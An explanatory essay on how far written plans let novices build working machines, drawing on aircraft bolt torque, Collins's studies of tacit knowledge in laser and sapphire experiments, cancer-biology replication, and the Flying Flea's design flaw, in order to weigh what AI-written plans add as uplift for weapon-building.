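# How far written plans carry dangerous builds without hands-on skill

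## From a written plan to a working machine

A plan is a set of written or drawn instructions that should be enough for someone to build a thing from raw materials. People build boats, radios and aircraft from plans, but many never finish or end up with something that does not work. Whether a plan is enough has become a question in AI safety because language models now write technical plans on request. Developers try to stop their models from writing plans for weapons, and how much this matters depends on how likely a stranger with complete instructions is to build a dangerous machine that works.

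No single figure answers this. The answer varies with the machine and the stranger, and attempts can break down at quite different points, so it helps to divide the path into five stages:

1. Having a sound design. The instructions describe a machine that would work if somebody built it exactly as drawn.
2. Obtaining parts and tools. The builder gets the right materials, has grounds for believing that they are what the seller claims, and has the equipment to work them.
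3. Finishing the build. The builder carries out every step, which may take years, and does not give up.
4. Finding the errors. The builder notices what went wrong along the way and corrects it before it matters.
5. Operating the result. Somebody gets the finished machine to do what it is for.

An attempt has to get through all five, so its overall chance is a product:

P(success) = P(design) × P(parts) × P(build) × P(errors found) × P(operation)

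Each factor is the chance of passing that stage for someone who has already passed the earlier ones. With an invented 80 percent at each of the five stages, the product is about 33 percent, and with 50 percent it is about 3 percent. This arithmetic is useful but easy to abuse, because any task will look impossible if it is divided into enough stages and each is given a modest guessed chance. In real builds, success at one stage is related to success at the others. Someone careful enough to check where the metal came from is probably careful enough to catch a bad joint. A builder who finds an error can also redo the work. Still, the product shows that a perfect plan settles only the design. The plan may help with the other stages, but people disagree about how much.

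### One bolt

Mechanics sometimes tighten engine bolts incorrectly even though the manual gives each bolt's size, place and torque, meaning how hard to twist the nut. In *Take Time to Torque* (2016), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents, counted over 45 accidents and incidents between 2009 and 2015 in which maintenance personnel had put the wrong torque on engine fasteners. Too little or too much torque can break the bolt or strip the threads, which loosens the joint.

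Clamping force holds a bolted joint together, but an ordinary wrench does not measure it. Barrett (1990), in *Fastener Torque*, part of a NASA design manual, gives the usual shortcut, T = KFd, where T is the torque, F the clamping force, d the bolt diameter, and K a number that depends on thread shape and friction. If the friction coefficient at both rubbing surfaces drops from 0.20 to 0.10, K falls from 0.250 to 0.133, and the same torque produces nearly twice the clamping force. Oil on the thread therefore changes how much force a given torque produces. Engineers commonly assume that K is 0.2, but Barrett thinks 0.15 is more realistic for steel on steel. A builder who assumes 0.2 and aims for three quarters of the force at which the bolt starts to stretch permanently will reach that force if K is actually 0.15.

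Barrett puts the error in clamping force at about 35 percent either way for a mechanic who works by feel, and a torque wrench reduces it only to 25 percent. Getting it down to 1 percent takes strain gauges on the bolt, which cost some twenty times as much as working by feel. Self-locking nuts add another difficulty because they drag on the thread before they clamp anything. *AC 43.13-1B* (1998), a repair manual from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the least drag that a reused nut must still have, such as 10 inch-pounds for a half-inch fine thread. Barrett lists the question of whether to add this drag to the normal torque among the things that cause trouble, so a builder whose drawing gives a single torque figure has to know whether it includes the drag.

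None of this has to show at the time. In one NTSB case, mechanics refitted two cylinders too loosely, and the engine ran for 231 hours before the crankshaft broke in flight. In another, a pilot changed the oil, found a lot of metal in the filter, and took it for harmless debris from newly overhauled cylinders. The pilot flew despite the concerns of people at the airport, and the crankshaft failed.

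The people who tightened these bolts did aircraft maintenance and had manuals to consult, so the cases don't show how much worse a beginner would do. They also suggest that the problem is partly inattention, not just lack of skill. The NTSB's inexpensive remedy for inattention is to have a second person check the torque with a different wrench.

### Kits, tacit knowledge, novices and uplift

A kit is a set of made or part-made components that a manufacturer sells with instructions for assembly. Unlike a plan, it spares the builder most of the shopping and some of the making. *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (NTSB, 2012) reports a claim by Van's Aircraft, a kit maker, that the "quick-build" version of several of its models cuts building time by 35 to 40 percent. People who work from plans have to find everything themselves. Aircraft Spruce, the parts seller that supplied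 the text of Flying's *How to Build an Airplane*, says there that builders used to spend two to four hours searching for materials for every hour of building, but can now order everything for the airframe with a single phone call. The company has an interest in saying so, though the change is plausible. Most amateur builders in the United States now use kits, so their successes are weaker evidence than they seem of what people can build from plans alone.

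Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses but that the instructions do not contain, whether or not anyone could write it down. For example, Barrett described the effect of oil on a bolt in 1990, but it is still tacit for a builder whose drawing omits it. The smooth, even pull on the wrench that the NTSB recommends is closer to bodily skill, the part of tacit knowledge that depends on trained hands and eyes and comes only with practice.

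A novice is a person with little or no hands-on experience of the task at issue, so the same person can be a novice at one stage and an expert at another. For example, an expert airline captain who has never set a rivet is a novice at building aircraft.

Uplift is how much a tool increases a person's chance of success compared with the resources they would otherwise have used. To use invented figures again, if 2 in 100 strangers would succeed with a library and a search engine, and 3 in 100 would succeed if they also had an AI system, the uplift is one percentage point. If the AI's plan only repeats what the strangers would have found and understood anyway, the uplift is zero. A rough text can therefore add more than a correct, detailed and alarming one if it supplies the one thing people were stuck on.

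### Dangerous to whom

Dangerous builds differ in whom they endanger. A home-built aircraft is dangerous mainly to the person who builds and flies it. When the FAA announced wider rules in July 2025 for light-sport aircraft, which manufacturers build to an industry standard, it presented these aircraft as a safe alternative to amateur-built ones. A weapon is dangerous to other people, and a mistake in building one will often protect the intended victims.

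Success rates from aviation are a poor guide to other machines, because the comparison can mislead in either direction. An aircraft has to work on every flight, for hundreds of hours, with its builder inside, while a weapon may need to work only once. In that respect, a failure rate from aviation would make weapons look harder to build than they are. But an aircraft builder can ask strangers for advice, order parts under a real name and test the result openly, and somebody who has to hide can do much less of that. Which difference matters more probably varies from one machine to the next. The places where builders get stuck, and why, seem more likely to apply to other machines.

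### Why home-built aircraft, and the rules they fly under

Amateur aviation is a useful source because so much of it is public. Anyone can buy the designs. The builder is often new to building, though usually not to flying. The NTSB found that pilots of amateur-built aircraft had at least as much total flying experience as pilots of comparable aircraft. Professionals also try to find out why machines fail. For its 2012 study, the NTSB investigated in depth all 224 accidents involving amateur-built aircraft in the United States in 2011. It also drew on a survey of owners and builders by the Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA), the main organisation of people who build their own aircraft.

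The FAA may have no record of a project that its builder abandons. US builders do not have to register a project when they begin it, and the FAA advises them to apply 60 to 120 days before they expect to finish.

Under the US federal regulation *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates*, in the eCFR, an aircraft qualifies as amateur-built only if people building solely for their own education or recreation made the major portion of it. The FAA explains in *Airworthiness Certification for Amateur-Built Aircraft* that this means more than fifty percent. In *Certification and Operation of Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2009), which it still lists as active guidance, the FAA gives the example of a kit maker that has done 40 percent of the fabrication and assembly, leaving the builder free to hire others for less than 10 percent. Meeting this requirement does not show that the aircraft is safe.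 The FAA approves neither the designs nor the kits, and it considers design standards impractical because amateurs build such varied aircraft.

An FAA inspector, or a private person authorised by the FAA, inspects the aircraft once, when it is ready to fly. The inspector looks it over with the panels open and reviews the builder's log and photographs, but will not usually ask the builder to take anything apart, so a loose bolt deep inside a closed structure could well pass. During construction, the FAA leaves the checking to anyone the builder can find, such as experienced volunteers from the EAA. The NTSB has pointed out that aviation authorities in some other countries want to approve the project beforehand or inspect materials and workmanship along the way. The looser American system is riskier for builders, but it also makes their situation more like that of a stranger working alone from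 a set of instructions.

Next comes the test period, which regulators call Phase I. The FAA requires 25 flying hours if it has certificated the combination of engine and propeller, and 40 if it has not. Since 2023 it has also accepted a plan that ends when the builder has completed a list of test tasks instead of a number of hours, as described in its *Amateur-Built Aircraft and Ultralight Flight Testing Handbook* (2023). During this period the builder may not carry passengers and must fly over open water or thinly populated country with light air traffic. The FAA also used to assign each aircraft a test area, but it stopped doing so automatically in 2026, as the EAA reported in *FAA Issues Order 8130.2M* (2026). The operator now normally chooses a suitable place.

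At the end of the test period, the builder writes in the logbook that the aircraft is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics. No official has to look at the test results. The state mostly lets builders risk their own lives and keeps other people out of the way until the aircraft has flown for a while. The builder is almost entirely responsible for judging the design and finding errors.

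### The dispute over hands-on skill

People who think about the misuse of AI disagree about how much of a barrier missing hands-on skill is. Some consider it a strong one. They argue that a lack of documents has rarely been what stopped an attacker, and that a better document leaves the hands-on work about as hard as before. Others think the barrier is weak, or that it used to be strong and is eroding, because people can learn skills. Aircraft Spruce, in the Flying article, maintains that nearly anybody of ordinary intelligence can learn to build an aircraft, and mentions high school students and prisoners who have done so. Suppliers also now sell ready-made parts that builders once had to make. An AI system, unlike a printed plan, can respond when a builder writes back that a part does not fit.

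Both camps could accept every fact about the bolt. Those who trust the barrier would stress that the clamping force depends on things that may not appear in a drawing, and that even working mechanics get it wrong. Those who doubt it would reply that the missing explanation has been in print for decades, and that a patient assistant could bring it up at the right moment. Much of the disagreement is about how much tacit knowledge is merely missing from the page and how much is bodily skill. It also matters how many times a builder can fail and try again, and whether the builder can tell that an attempt has failed.

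Experiments can partly settle whether hands-on skill is a strong barrier. If it is, novices with AI help should answer questions about a task much better than they perform it. That gap should be small if the barrier is weak, and should shrink as AI systems improve if the barrier is eroding.

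## What written instructions leave out

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. A person can learn every fact in a swimming manual and still be unable to swim. Ryle was arguing against the view that people who act skilfully must always consult a rule and then apply it. Applying a rule also takes skill, so on this view they would need another rule for applying the first, and so on without end, and nobody could ever begin. Instructions therefore always leave something to the reader, however long they are, though the gap may be small for an experienced electrician, who may need only a few words.

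The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which he summed up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve brings the bicycle upright. Polanyi pointed out that, for a given lean, the radius of the curve must increase with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and learning it would not help a beginner to ride.

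Riding a bicycle makes it easy to distinguish missing instructions from missing physical skill. Cyclists follow a rule without knowing it. A physicist can work out that rule and write it down, but a beginner still can't do the calculation and turn the handlebars in time.

### The length of a lead

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how professional physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which he called Origin, first ran one in early 1968 and kept it secret for two years. The laser was small, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, much of it for things that any laser laboratory would have. Anybody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

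In the summer of 1971, he located seven British laboratories, two government laboratories and five university departments, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He found them by asking each laboratory who else was working on the laser. As a check, he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work, but he found no others. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

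Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished internal reports, though several people had tried. Apart from Origin, the laboratories learned to build working lasers through contact with a laboratory that already had one. Usually this meant visits and telephone calls, but in four of the twelve links he traced, somebody moved to another laboratory for a longer time. Builders often went home after one visit, failed, and then called or went back. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who knew the details but had never built the laser, and both failed. Another British group, which started too late to be in his sample, built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser. It didn't work, they couldn't explain why, and they gave up.

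He described one cause of such failures much later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser has a large, heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge. Builders who had only a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, and the lead to the top electrode was then too long for the laser to work. Builders who had visited a working laser had seen a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built one too.

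The diagram misled people because the lines in a circuit diagram show which parts connect, but not how long the wires should be. In many circuits the length hardly matters. But every wire has some inductance, which resists changes in the current, and a longer wire has more of it. Under a voltage V, the current through an inductance L can grow no faster than V/L. The TEA laser needs an electrical pulse too short for an arc to form in the gas, and a long lead can slow the pulse enough to let one form. A builder who checked the finished machine against the diagram would have found no mistake, because all the connections matched.

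Instructions can also imply that a build needs more precision than it does. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that tried to meet this standard found it impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. Collins estimated that the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

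The laser case is an imperfect test of written instructions, because at least part of what the builders lacked was information that other people had chosen not to print. Harry Collins said in the Physics Today interview that the journals had contained very good information on how to build the laser. But in his original paper, he reported that some physicists had told him the early articles would have been more misleading than helpful. A member of Origin also told him that a published article gives "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Several laboratories were competing, and some answered visitors' questions truthfully without volunteering anything.

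A fairer test was just beginning in 1974. By then a journal had printed unusually complete instructions for a more advanced version of the laser, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory that set out to follow them first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, it changed the electrode material and decided to pay someone else to make the electrodes. Collins published before the outcome was known. He did not claim that building the laser from print was impossible, and he mentioned that a British government laboratory and a French one had been no more than six months behind Origin with the advanced version. He also thought the laser probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was so new that physicists had learned little of the relevant know-how in their training.

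### Twenty years of sapphire

Laboratories in the West needed about twenty years to repeat one measurement of how long a crystal rings, although the task sounds easier than building a laser. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed the physicists who managed it.

A sapphire cylinder rings when something sets it vibrating, and its quality factor, Q, expresses how slowly the vibration dies away. If the crystal vibrates f times a second, the vibration falls to half its size in a time

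t = Q ln 2 / (πf)

The crystals in the study vibrated about 40,000 times a second. A team at Moscow State University, led by Vladimir Braginsky, reported a Q of 400 million, which corresponds to about 37 minutes. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this because they were considering sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow got a Q above about 50 million, which corresponds to less than five minutes. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian result, and Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) describes the mistrust and antagonism between the two sides.

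The crystal is hard to hold without draining its energy. Experimenters hang it in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and friction against the thread or in the clamp above makes the ringing die sooner. In the summer of 1998, Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov came back the next summer, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q above 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

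By then the Glasgow group had learned several things from watching Checkhov. They had been using long threads, similar in length to those they would need in a full-size detector. Checkhov kept his as short as possible, which made the thread less likely to vibrate with the crystal and draw off its energy. A diagram in a book by the Russian team shows a very short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic drawing in which the length meant nothing. The Glasgow group went wrong by ignoring the length shown, whereas laser builders would have gone wrong by following the lengths in their diagram, and neither drawing indicated whether its lengths mattered.

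The same book mentions that a fatty film, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal. The right amount was harder to specify. Too little fat made the thread stick and slip, while too much made the crystal wobble, and an experimenter in Glasgow judged the amount by looking at the band of grease left on the sapphire. Checkhov sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied him and found that only some of them had suitable skin, so they recorded in their notebooks whose grease they used on each thread.

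The leader of the Glasgow group thought the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a value after getting it several times in one morning, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days. Checkhov also pumped out less of the air in trial runs, which saved time and let him do more of them. Collins suggests that scientists should publish how hard a result was to get, such as how many months and failed runs it took at first and how many runs it takes now. This wouldn't teach anyone to grease a thread, but it would help them decide whether to keep going after many failures. People also persist longer if they are sure that the thing can work. A physicist told Collins that nobody who built a helium–neon laser would have the patience to get it started without knowing that it could be done.

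High readings were also possible without personal contact. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result, using a tungsten wire instead of the thread.

### What better writing could supply

Collins divides the tacit knowledge that scientists can pass on through personal contact into five types. His descriptions suggest whether an author could supply each type in writing, though he doesn't sort them that way himself.

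| Type | A harmless example | Could better writing supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed knowledge: the expert keeps a trick back, or the journal has no room for it | A cook publishes a recipe without its best spice | Yes, if the expert is willing and has the space |
| Mismatched salience: expert and learner pay attention to different things | Glasgow's long threads and Moscow's short ones | Yes, once somebody notices the difference |
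| Ostensive knowledge: the learner has to see or feel it, or have someone point to it | The right band of grease on a crystal | Only in part |
| Unrecognised knowledge: the expert does something that matters without realising it | A baker always uses the same warm shelf, and the apprentice copies the habit | Not until somebody finds out that it matters |
| Uncognised knowledge: people do it without knowing how | Speaking one's first language grammatically | No, at least for now |

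Some gaps fall under several types. Collins thinks greasing the thread involved mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognised knowledge. He found no uncognised knowledge passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general language and habits of experimental science. A novice who has never worked in a laboratory or workshop may lack these too, so professionals' difficulties with instructions probably understate a novice's.

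In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins replaced an earlier list with a division into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. Somebody could in principle write down any piece of relational tacit knowledge, but it stays unwritten because of social relations. For instance, people keep secrets or don't realise what a stranger needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans give the example of what scientists need to build or handle their equipment. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in community life. Balancing on a bicycle is somatic, but riding in traffic is partly collective, because a cyclist has to understand what local drivers expect.

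In these terms, the knowledge about the laser lead was relational. Once somebody had noticed the problem, one sentence about where to put the capacitor would have been enough. Manual skill is somatic, so a text can at most save beginners time by telling them what to practise and how to recognise a good result. The other option is to remove the need for the skill. Collins lists this among the ways in which difficult procedures become routine, with somebody working out a mechanical or "turnkey" method. An aircraft kit does this when it includes a part that the manufacturer has already shaped.

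### Knowledge that nobody had reason to write down

Researchers have described tacit knowledge in fields as different as veterinary surgery and weapons programmes, but some economists suspect that researchers apply the label too readily. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue that much of what people call tacit is only unwritten, because writing it down, or codifying it, was not worth the effort. A good manual takes up an expert's time, which may not be worthwhile if there are few readers, if the method will soon change, or if somebody else gets the benefit. They also point out that a group may have absorbed its manuals so thoroughly that nobody opens them any more. An outsider then sees people working without instructions and concludes that no instructions could exist.

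Scientists seem to have little incentive to write detailed instructions. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reproducible Research* (2014), David Crotty recalls editing a journal of biological methods that offered laboratories a peer-reviewed publication in return for a detailed protocol. Getting scientists to write these was "like pulling teeth", and the journal had to commission nearly everything it printed. A publisher of filmed methods replied to him that funders pay for new results, not for showing others how to get them. The TEA laser builders had an even stronger reason to leave things out, since they were competing with their readers.

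The economists' argument is weaker for the grease on the thread, because the Russians did write about it and their description still wasn't enough. An economist could answer that someone could have weighed the grease and photographed the band, but nobody did because only a few laboratories cared. That seems plausible to me for grease, but not for riding a bicycle, where a beginner would struggle even with complete instructions.

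A larger problem is that experts often did not know which details mattered, so they could not have written them down. Collins reported that the laboratories with working lasers did not understand everything that made the lasers work. Origin's spokesman needed his previous experience to see that another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people at the time thought quite insignificant. AI systems have made writing very easy, so they might supply many details that experts knew but never had reason to print. But if nobody had noticed a detail, the system would have to work it out from theory, as a good engineer might have done with the lead, or from what the builder reports after failing.

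### Published experiments as instructions

The laser and the sapphire are hand-picked cases. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, is a better source for a count. Errington, Denis and colleagues report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the project set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. The team could not design a complete protocol for any of them from the published paper alone. They needed few clarifications for 9 percent of the experiments, some for 40 percent, and moderate to extreme clarifications for the rest. The original scientists were very or extremely helpful with 41 percent of the experiments, but gave no help or did not reply for 32 percent. When asked for the details of a protocol, one scientist replied that "a standard procedure was used", an example of the absorbed manual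 the economists had in mind.

Zero out of 193 makes the gaps seem worse than they were, because the team wanted to match the original experiments closely and counted even a missing catalogue number. A competent laboratory can often fill such gaps with its own usual practice, and the project sometimes did this. The later stages are more informative about skill, because by then outside experts had reviewed the protocols and the written instructions were about as good as anyone could make them. The teams also often had the original materials. Of the 76 experiments they started, 25 ran as written. The other 51 needed changes, and the teams could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of them. In one case, the protocol required at least 80 percent of a batch of cells to show an added gene. The laboratory tried repeatedly, with new cells and with changes the original scientists suggested, but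 stopped when costs kept rising and it saw no solution.

The project completed 50 experiments, about a quarter of the original list. Some of the others were not completed because of lack of money and slow paperwork, so that fraction is not a success rate for following instructions. An experiment counted as completed if it ran to the end, whether or not the result agreed with the original.

Even a basic step can cause trouble. Hines and colleagues (2014) described how two laboratories, in Berkeley and Boston, used the same protocol to sort cells from the same breast tissue but could not get similar results. Crotty recounts in The Scholarly Kitchen that they spent a year examining the process before finding that they stirred the tissue at different speeds while breaking it down. Crotty suspects it took so long because everyone looked at the complicated steps first. One reader objected that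 an independent laboratory would have spotted the difference at once by comparing protocols. Another replied that the two groups had compared protocols without success, and found the answer only when they did the experiment side by side. Video would have shown the stirring only if the person filming had thought to include it.

Mina Bissell, who led the Berkeley group, had already described such problems in *The risks of the replication drive* (Bissell, 2013). Members of her own laboratory, she wrote, often need months, and sometimes a year, to repeat some of its earlier experiments, although they can ask the people who did them. She was arguing against a campaign to have outside companies check published results, so she had a motive to stress how difficult her work is. She advised anyone who gets stuck to call the original scientists and, if that fails, to visit them or invite one over, which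 is much like what the laser builders did.

But some failures that look like missing skill are caused by bad material. Bissell describes colleagues at the company Genentech who had worked in her laboratory and knew its methods well, but could not reproduce the structure of its cell colonies. When the two groups exchanged materials, they traced the problem to cells from an outside cell bank. Crotty describes laboratories that lost nearly a year to differences between batches of collagen from a single supplier. Crotty also describes laboratories that moved to a new university and could not repeat their own results until they discovered that the local water was slightly different. Of the five stages, these researchers failed at obtaining parts, though they probably spent most of that time doubting their technique.

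The amount of unwritten knowledge needed also depends on the method. *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* compares ways of separating cells from mouse tissue. The scientists easily adopted a slow overnight method and got consistent results. Several published fast methods gave poor results, and the scientists concluded that these were hard to use without every detail from the people who had developed them. The banister rail worked for a similar reason, since the laser tolerated a roughly shaped electrode, though not a long lead.

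Once people have found the details missing from a protocol, newcomers can sometimes match earlier results. HMS LINCS, a research centre at Harvard Medical School, describes a study in which five centres received identical cells, drugs and growth media. Their measurements of how sensitive the cells were to the drugs still differed by as much as 200-fold. The scientists looked for the causes and improved both the experiment and the analysis. Two years after the study began, technicians who had never used the protocol could learn it and get results indistinguishable from the earlier ones. These technicians received training, so the improved instructions alone don't explain their success, but they evidently didn't need years of laboratory experience to acquire the necessary skill.

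### A missing detail or a false result

Someone who follows instructions and fails has to decide whether the text left something out or whether the original never worked. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen who helped to run the cancer project complained that scientists are too quick to blame a lack of skill when someone fails to repeat their work. He argued that a result only one person can obtain is of little use to anybody. Errington and colleagues allow that, in their own failures, the original procedure may not behave as reported, the new team may have departed from it without noticing, or everyone may have overlooked something that the effect depends on.

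Collins calls the worst version of this problem the experimenters' regress. People normally judge whether an experiment was done competently by whether it gives the right result. If they disagree about what the right result is, they lose this test and can argue indefinitely about whose attempt counts. Collins found the problem among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves in the 1970s, when nobody knew whether a good detector should detect anything. *Replication after Collins (2025)*, an ethnography of current replication studies in psychology, returns to this line of work and attributes to Collins and his allies the view that exact replication is impossible.

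That view matters less to builders whose machine makes success obvious. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so nobody had to argue about whether it worked. A high reading from sapphire was also convincing, because accidents can easily drain energy from a crystal but hardly ever add it. A low reading was much harder to interpret. After his first visit to Glasgow, Checkhov left the group a piece of sapphire he believed was very good. They tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks and never got a reading above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said.

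## When the published design is flawed: the Flying Flea and the BD-5

In 1934 the French designer Henri Mignet published *Le Sport de l'Air*, a book with plans and instructions for a small wooden aircraft, the HM.14. He called it the Pou-du-Ciel, and English speakers called it the Flying Flea. According to the Science Museum Group's *'Flying Flea' light aeroplane*, he meant it to be simple enough for the average man to build, and to fly without instruction. An English translation followed in 1935, and the RAF Museum's *Mignet Flying Flea* puts the estimated cost of building one at £75. Hundreds of people started building one, and some of those who finished died in dives that good workmanship alone would not have prevented.

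### How the Flea dived

The Flea had one wing above and in front of the pilot and a second just behind, on top of the fuselage. Pulling back on the stick tilted the front wing to a steeper angle, which raised the nose. Mignet was by his own account a poor pilot, and he wanted an aircraft that would not stall (lose lift because its wings met the air too steeply). *Mignet's HM-14*, a history of the first flights, describes how he studied the two wings for this danger in a home-made wind tunnel. He largely succeeded in preventing stalls, but the fatal accidents happened when pilots lowered the nose to approach an airfield and the dive grew steeper until they hit the ground. The aerodynamicist Barnaby Wainfan reviewed the evidence in two *Wind Tunnel* columns for Kitplanes and found at least seven such accidents, while one count from the time was 11.

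According to the popular explanation, pulling back made the dive worse. When the pilot pulled back, the rear edge of the front wing moved down towards the rear wing and narrowed the gap between them. Air supposedly rushed through faster and increased the rear wing's lift, which pushed the nose down further.

Wind-tunnel measurements contradict this. Wainfan points out that in the British tests at Farnborough, pulling back never turned the nose down at any angle tested. The investigators calculated that even in a very steep dive at about 160 mph, pulling hard back would produce a nose-up moment of about 4,500 pound-feet. The measurements also contradict a rival theory that the front wing stopped working because the slot effect disappeared. Darrol Stinton's textbook on aircraft design, quoted in Nest of Dragons' *Teething problems '34-36*, treats the airflow through the gap only as a possible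 contributor.

An aircraft is stable in pitch if the forces on it tend to raise the nose again after a gust lowers it. Wainfan's own explanation is that the Flea was stable only when its wings met the oncoming air at a large angle (a high angle of attack), partly because its centre of gravity lay far below the front wing.

A simplified calculation shows why the height matters. Suppose the wing is a height h above the centre of gravity and its lift is kα, where α is the angle of attack in radians and k is constant at a given speed. Lift acts at right angles to the oncoming air, so it leans slightly forward when α is positive, and the forward part is about kα². Because this force acts above the centre of gravity, it turns the nose down with a moment

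M = −hkα²

and the moment changes with the angle at the rate

dM/dα = −2hkα

A negative rate is stabilising. The stabilising effect is large at a high angle of attack, disappears at zero and becomes destabilising below zero. Most designers can ignore the effect because h is small in an ordinary aircraft, but h was large in the Flea.

The other problem was that the centre of gravity was often too far back. The Farnborough investigators found the Flea unstable in normal flight if it was more than 40 percent of the way from the front edge of the front wing to that wing's rear edge. Many Fleas flew with it as far back as 50 percent. The pilot sat behind the centre of gravity, so a heavy pilot moved it further back.

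A typical accident probably went like this:

1. The pilot pushed the stick forward to descend, which lowered the angle of attack.
2. At the lower angle the aircraft was unstable, and the nose kept dropping even if the pilot held the stick still.
3. To stop this, the pilot had to pull the stick back past its position before the dive. Pilots of ordinary aircraft do not expect to do that.
4. If the pilot pulled too late, or the controls did not let the front wing tilt far enough, the aircraft hit the ground before it could recover.

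In the worst case, pulling the stick fully back could not raise the nose. This happened at an angle of attack of −15 degrees in the British tests and −9 degrees in the French ones. Later writers often mistake these figures for the dive angle.

Mignet had not met the problem because his prototype had only 17 horsepower. At a given angle of attack, lift grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft that speeds up from 40 to 60 mph in level flight needs only about 44 percent of its former angle. His slow aircraft stayed at the high angles where it was reasonably stable, and Wainfan thinks he was too timid a pilot to have dived it deliberately. Later builders fitted more powerful engines, and some of these builders weighed more than Mignet. The harm came from the engines' extra power, not their extra weight, which was in the nose and would have moved the centre of gravity forward.

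By Mignet's account, the prototype had flown for only eight hours when he published. In the US, even an aircraft of a proven design must now usually complete 25 or 40 hours of test flying. But more hours would not necessarily have helped, because he could have flown the same slow machine gently for a year without finding the dive.

### The design or the builders

British officials at first declined to test a Flea. In May 1936 Philip Sassoon, the Under-Secretary of State for Air, told Parliament that Fleas were not all identical, so testing one would not settle the matter for the rest, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 27 May 1936*. The Farnborough investigators' measurements of their Flea supported his point. Both wings were twisted, and the angles of the left and right tips differed by as much as 1.5 degrees.

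The French tested a full-size Flea in the wind tunnel at Chalais-Meudon from 2 to 26 July 1936 (dates from Paul-Daniel, 2016, *ONERA: Archives des essais en soufflerie*). The New Zealand Herald's *The "Flying Flea"* (1936) reported their conclusion that a "100 per cent Mignet machine" was dangerous because it could not be righted once its instability had put it into a dive.

The British test in August was narrower, and the Air League, a flying association that had asked for it, drew a milder conclusion. The League had hoped to reproduce the fatal dive but could not afford to. Papers Past's *The "Flying Flea"*, a newspaper summary from that November, reports the League's view that a Flea could recover if the controls tilted the front wing far enough. Only a few degrees separated enough tilt from too little, so a builder who rigged the controls slightly wrong could make a risky design fatal.

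Still, two home-built aircraft in two countries gave essentially the same results. This suggests that the design was the main cause and that building errors made the problem worse in some aircraft.

Some experienced people recognised the danger early. Ingenium's *A flea making the news on both sides of the Atlantic, Part 2* describes how Stuart Graham, a Canadian inspector and pioneer bush pilot, flew a friend's Flea in the spring of 1936 and concluded that the design might be dangerous in some circumstances. The aircraft dived into the ground that July, but its engine had cut out first, so the crash doesn't prove him right. In Britain, the designer L. E. Baynes blamed the accidents in France mainly on centres of gravity that were too far back. He built a version with a much larger front wing, which flew well and didn't tend to steepen its dives.

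Flying skill gave less protection. The dead included the Air League's test pilot and a chief flying instructor in the Royal Air Force, according to a Times report in Papers Past's *The "Flying Flea"* (June 1936).

Mignet redesigned the Flea in 1936 so that pulling the stick fully back also reduced the angle of the rear wing. Stinton lists other fixes in later versions, including a wing with a rounded front edge, a gap between the wings where they had overlapped, and a limit on how far back the centre of gravity could be. Many aircraft with Mignet's wing arrangement have since flown safely.

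### 500 Fleas begun, 76 authorised

Museums disagree about when Britain banned the Flea. The Science Museum Group gives 1936, while the RAF Museum gives the summer of 1937, after a French ban in 1936. A British ban in 1936 cannot have been complete. Simpson (2017), in *HM.14 'Flying Flea' G-AEEH*, records that G-AEEH flew on four days in May 1937 and apparently once more on 21 June, and that its permit did not expire until May 1938. In late 1936, after the Farnborough results, the Air Ministry stopped renewing permits for Fleas without approved modifications. The restrictions therefore began in 1936, and the later date probably reflects when they took effect for aircraft that were still flying.

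The RAF Museum cites an estimate that 500 Fleas were under construction in Britain in 1936. A newspaper estimate in *Flying Flea Tests* (Papers Past) is nearly 1,000. Simpson counts 76 that received permission to fly between July 1935 and May 1939, about 15 percent of the lower estimate and 8 percent of the higher one.

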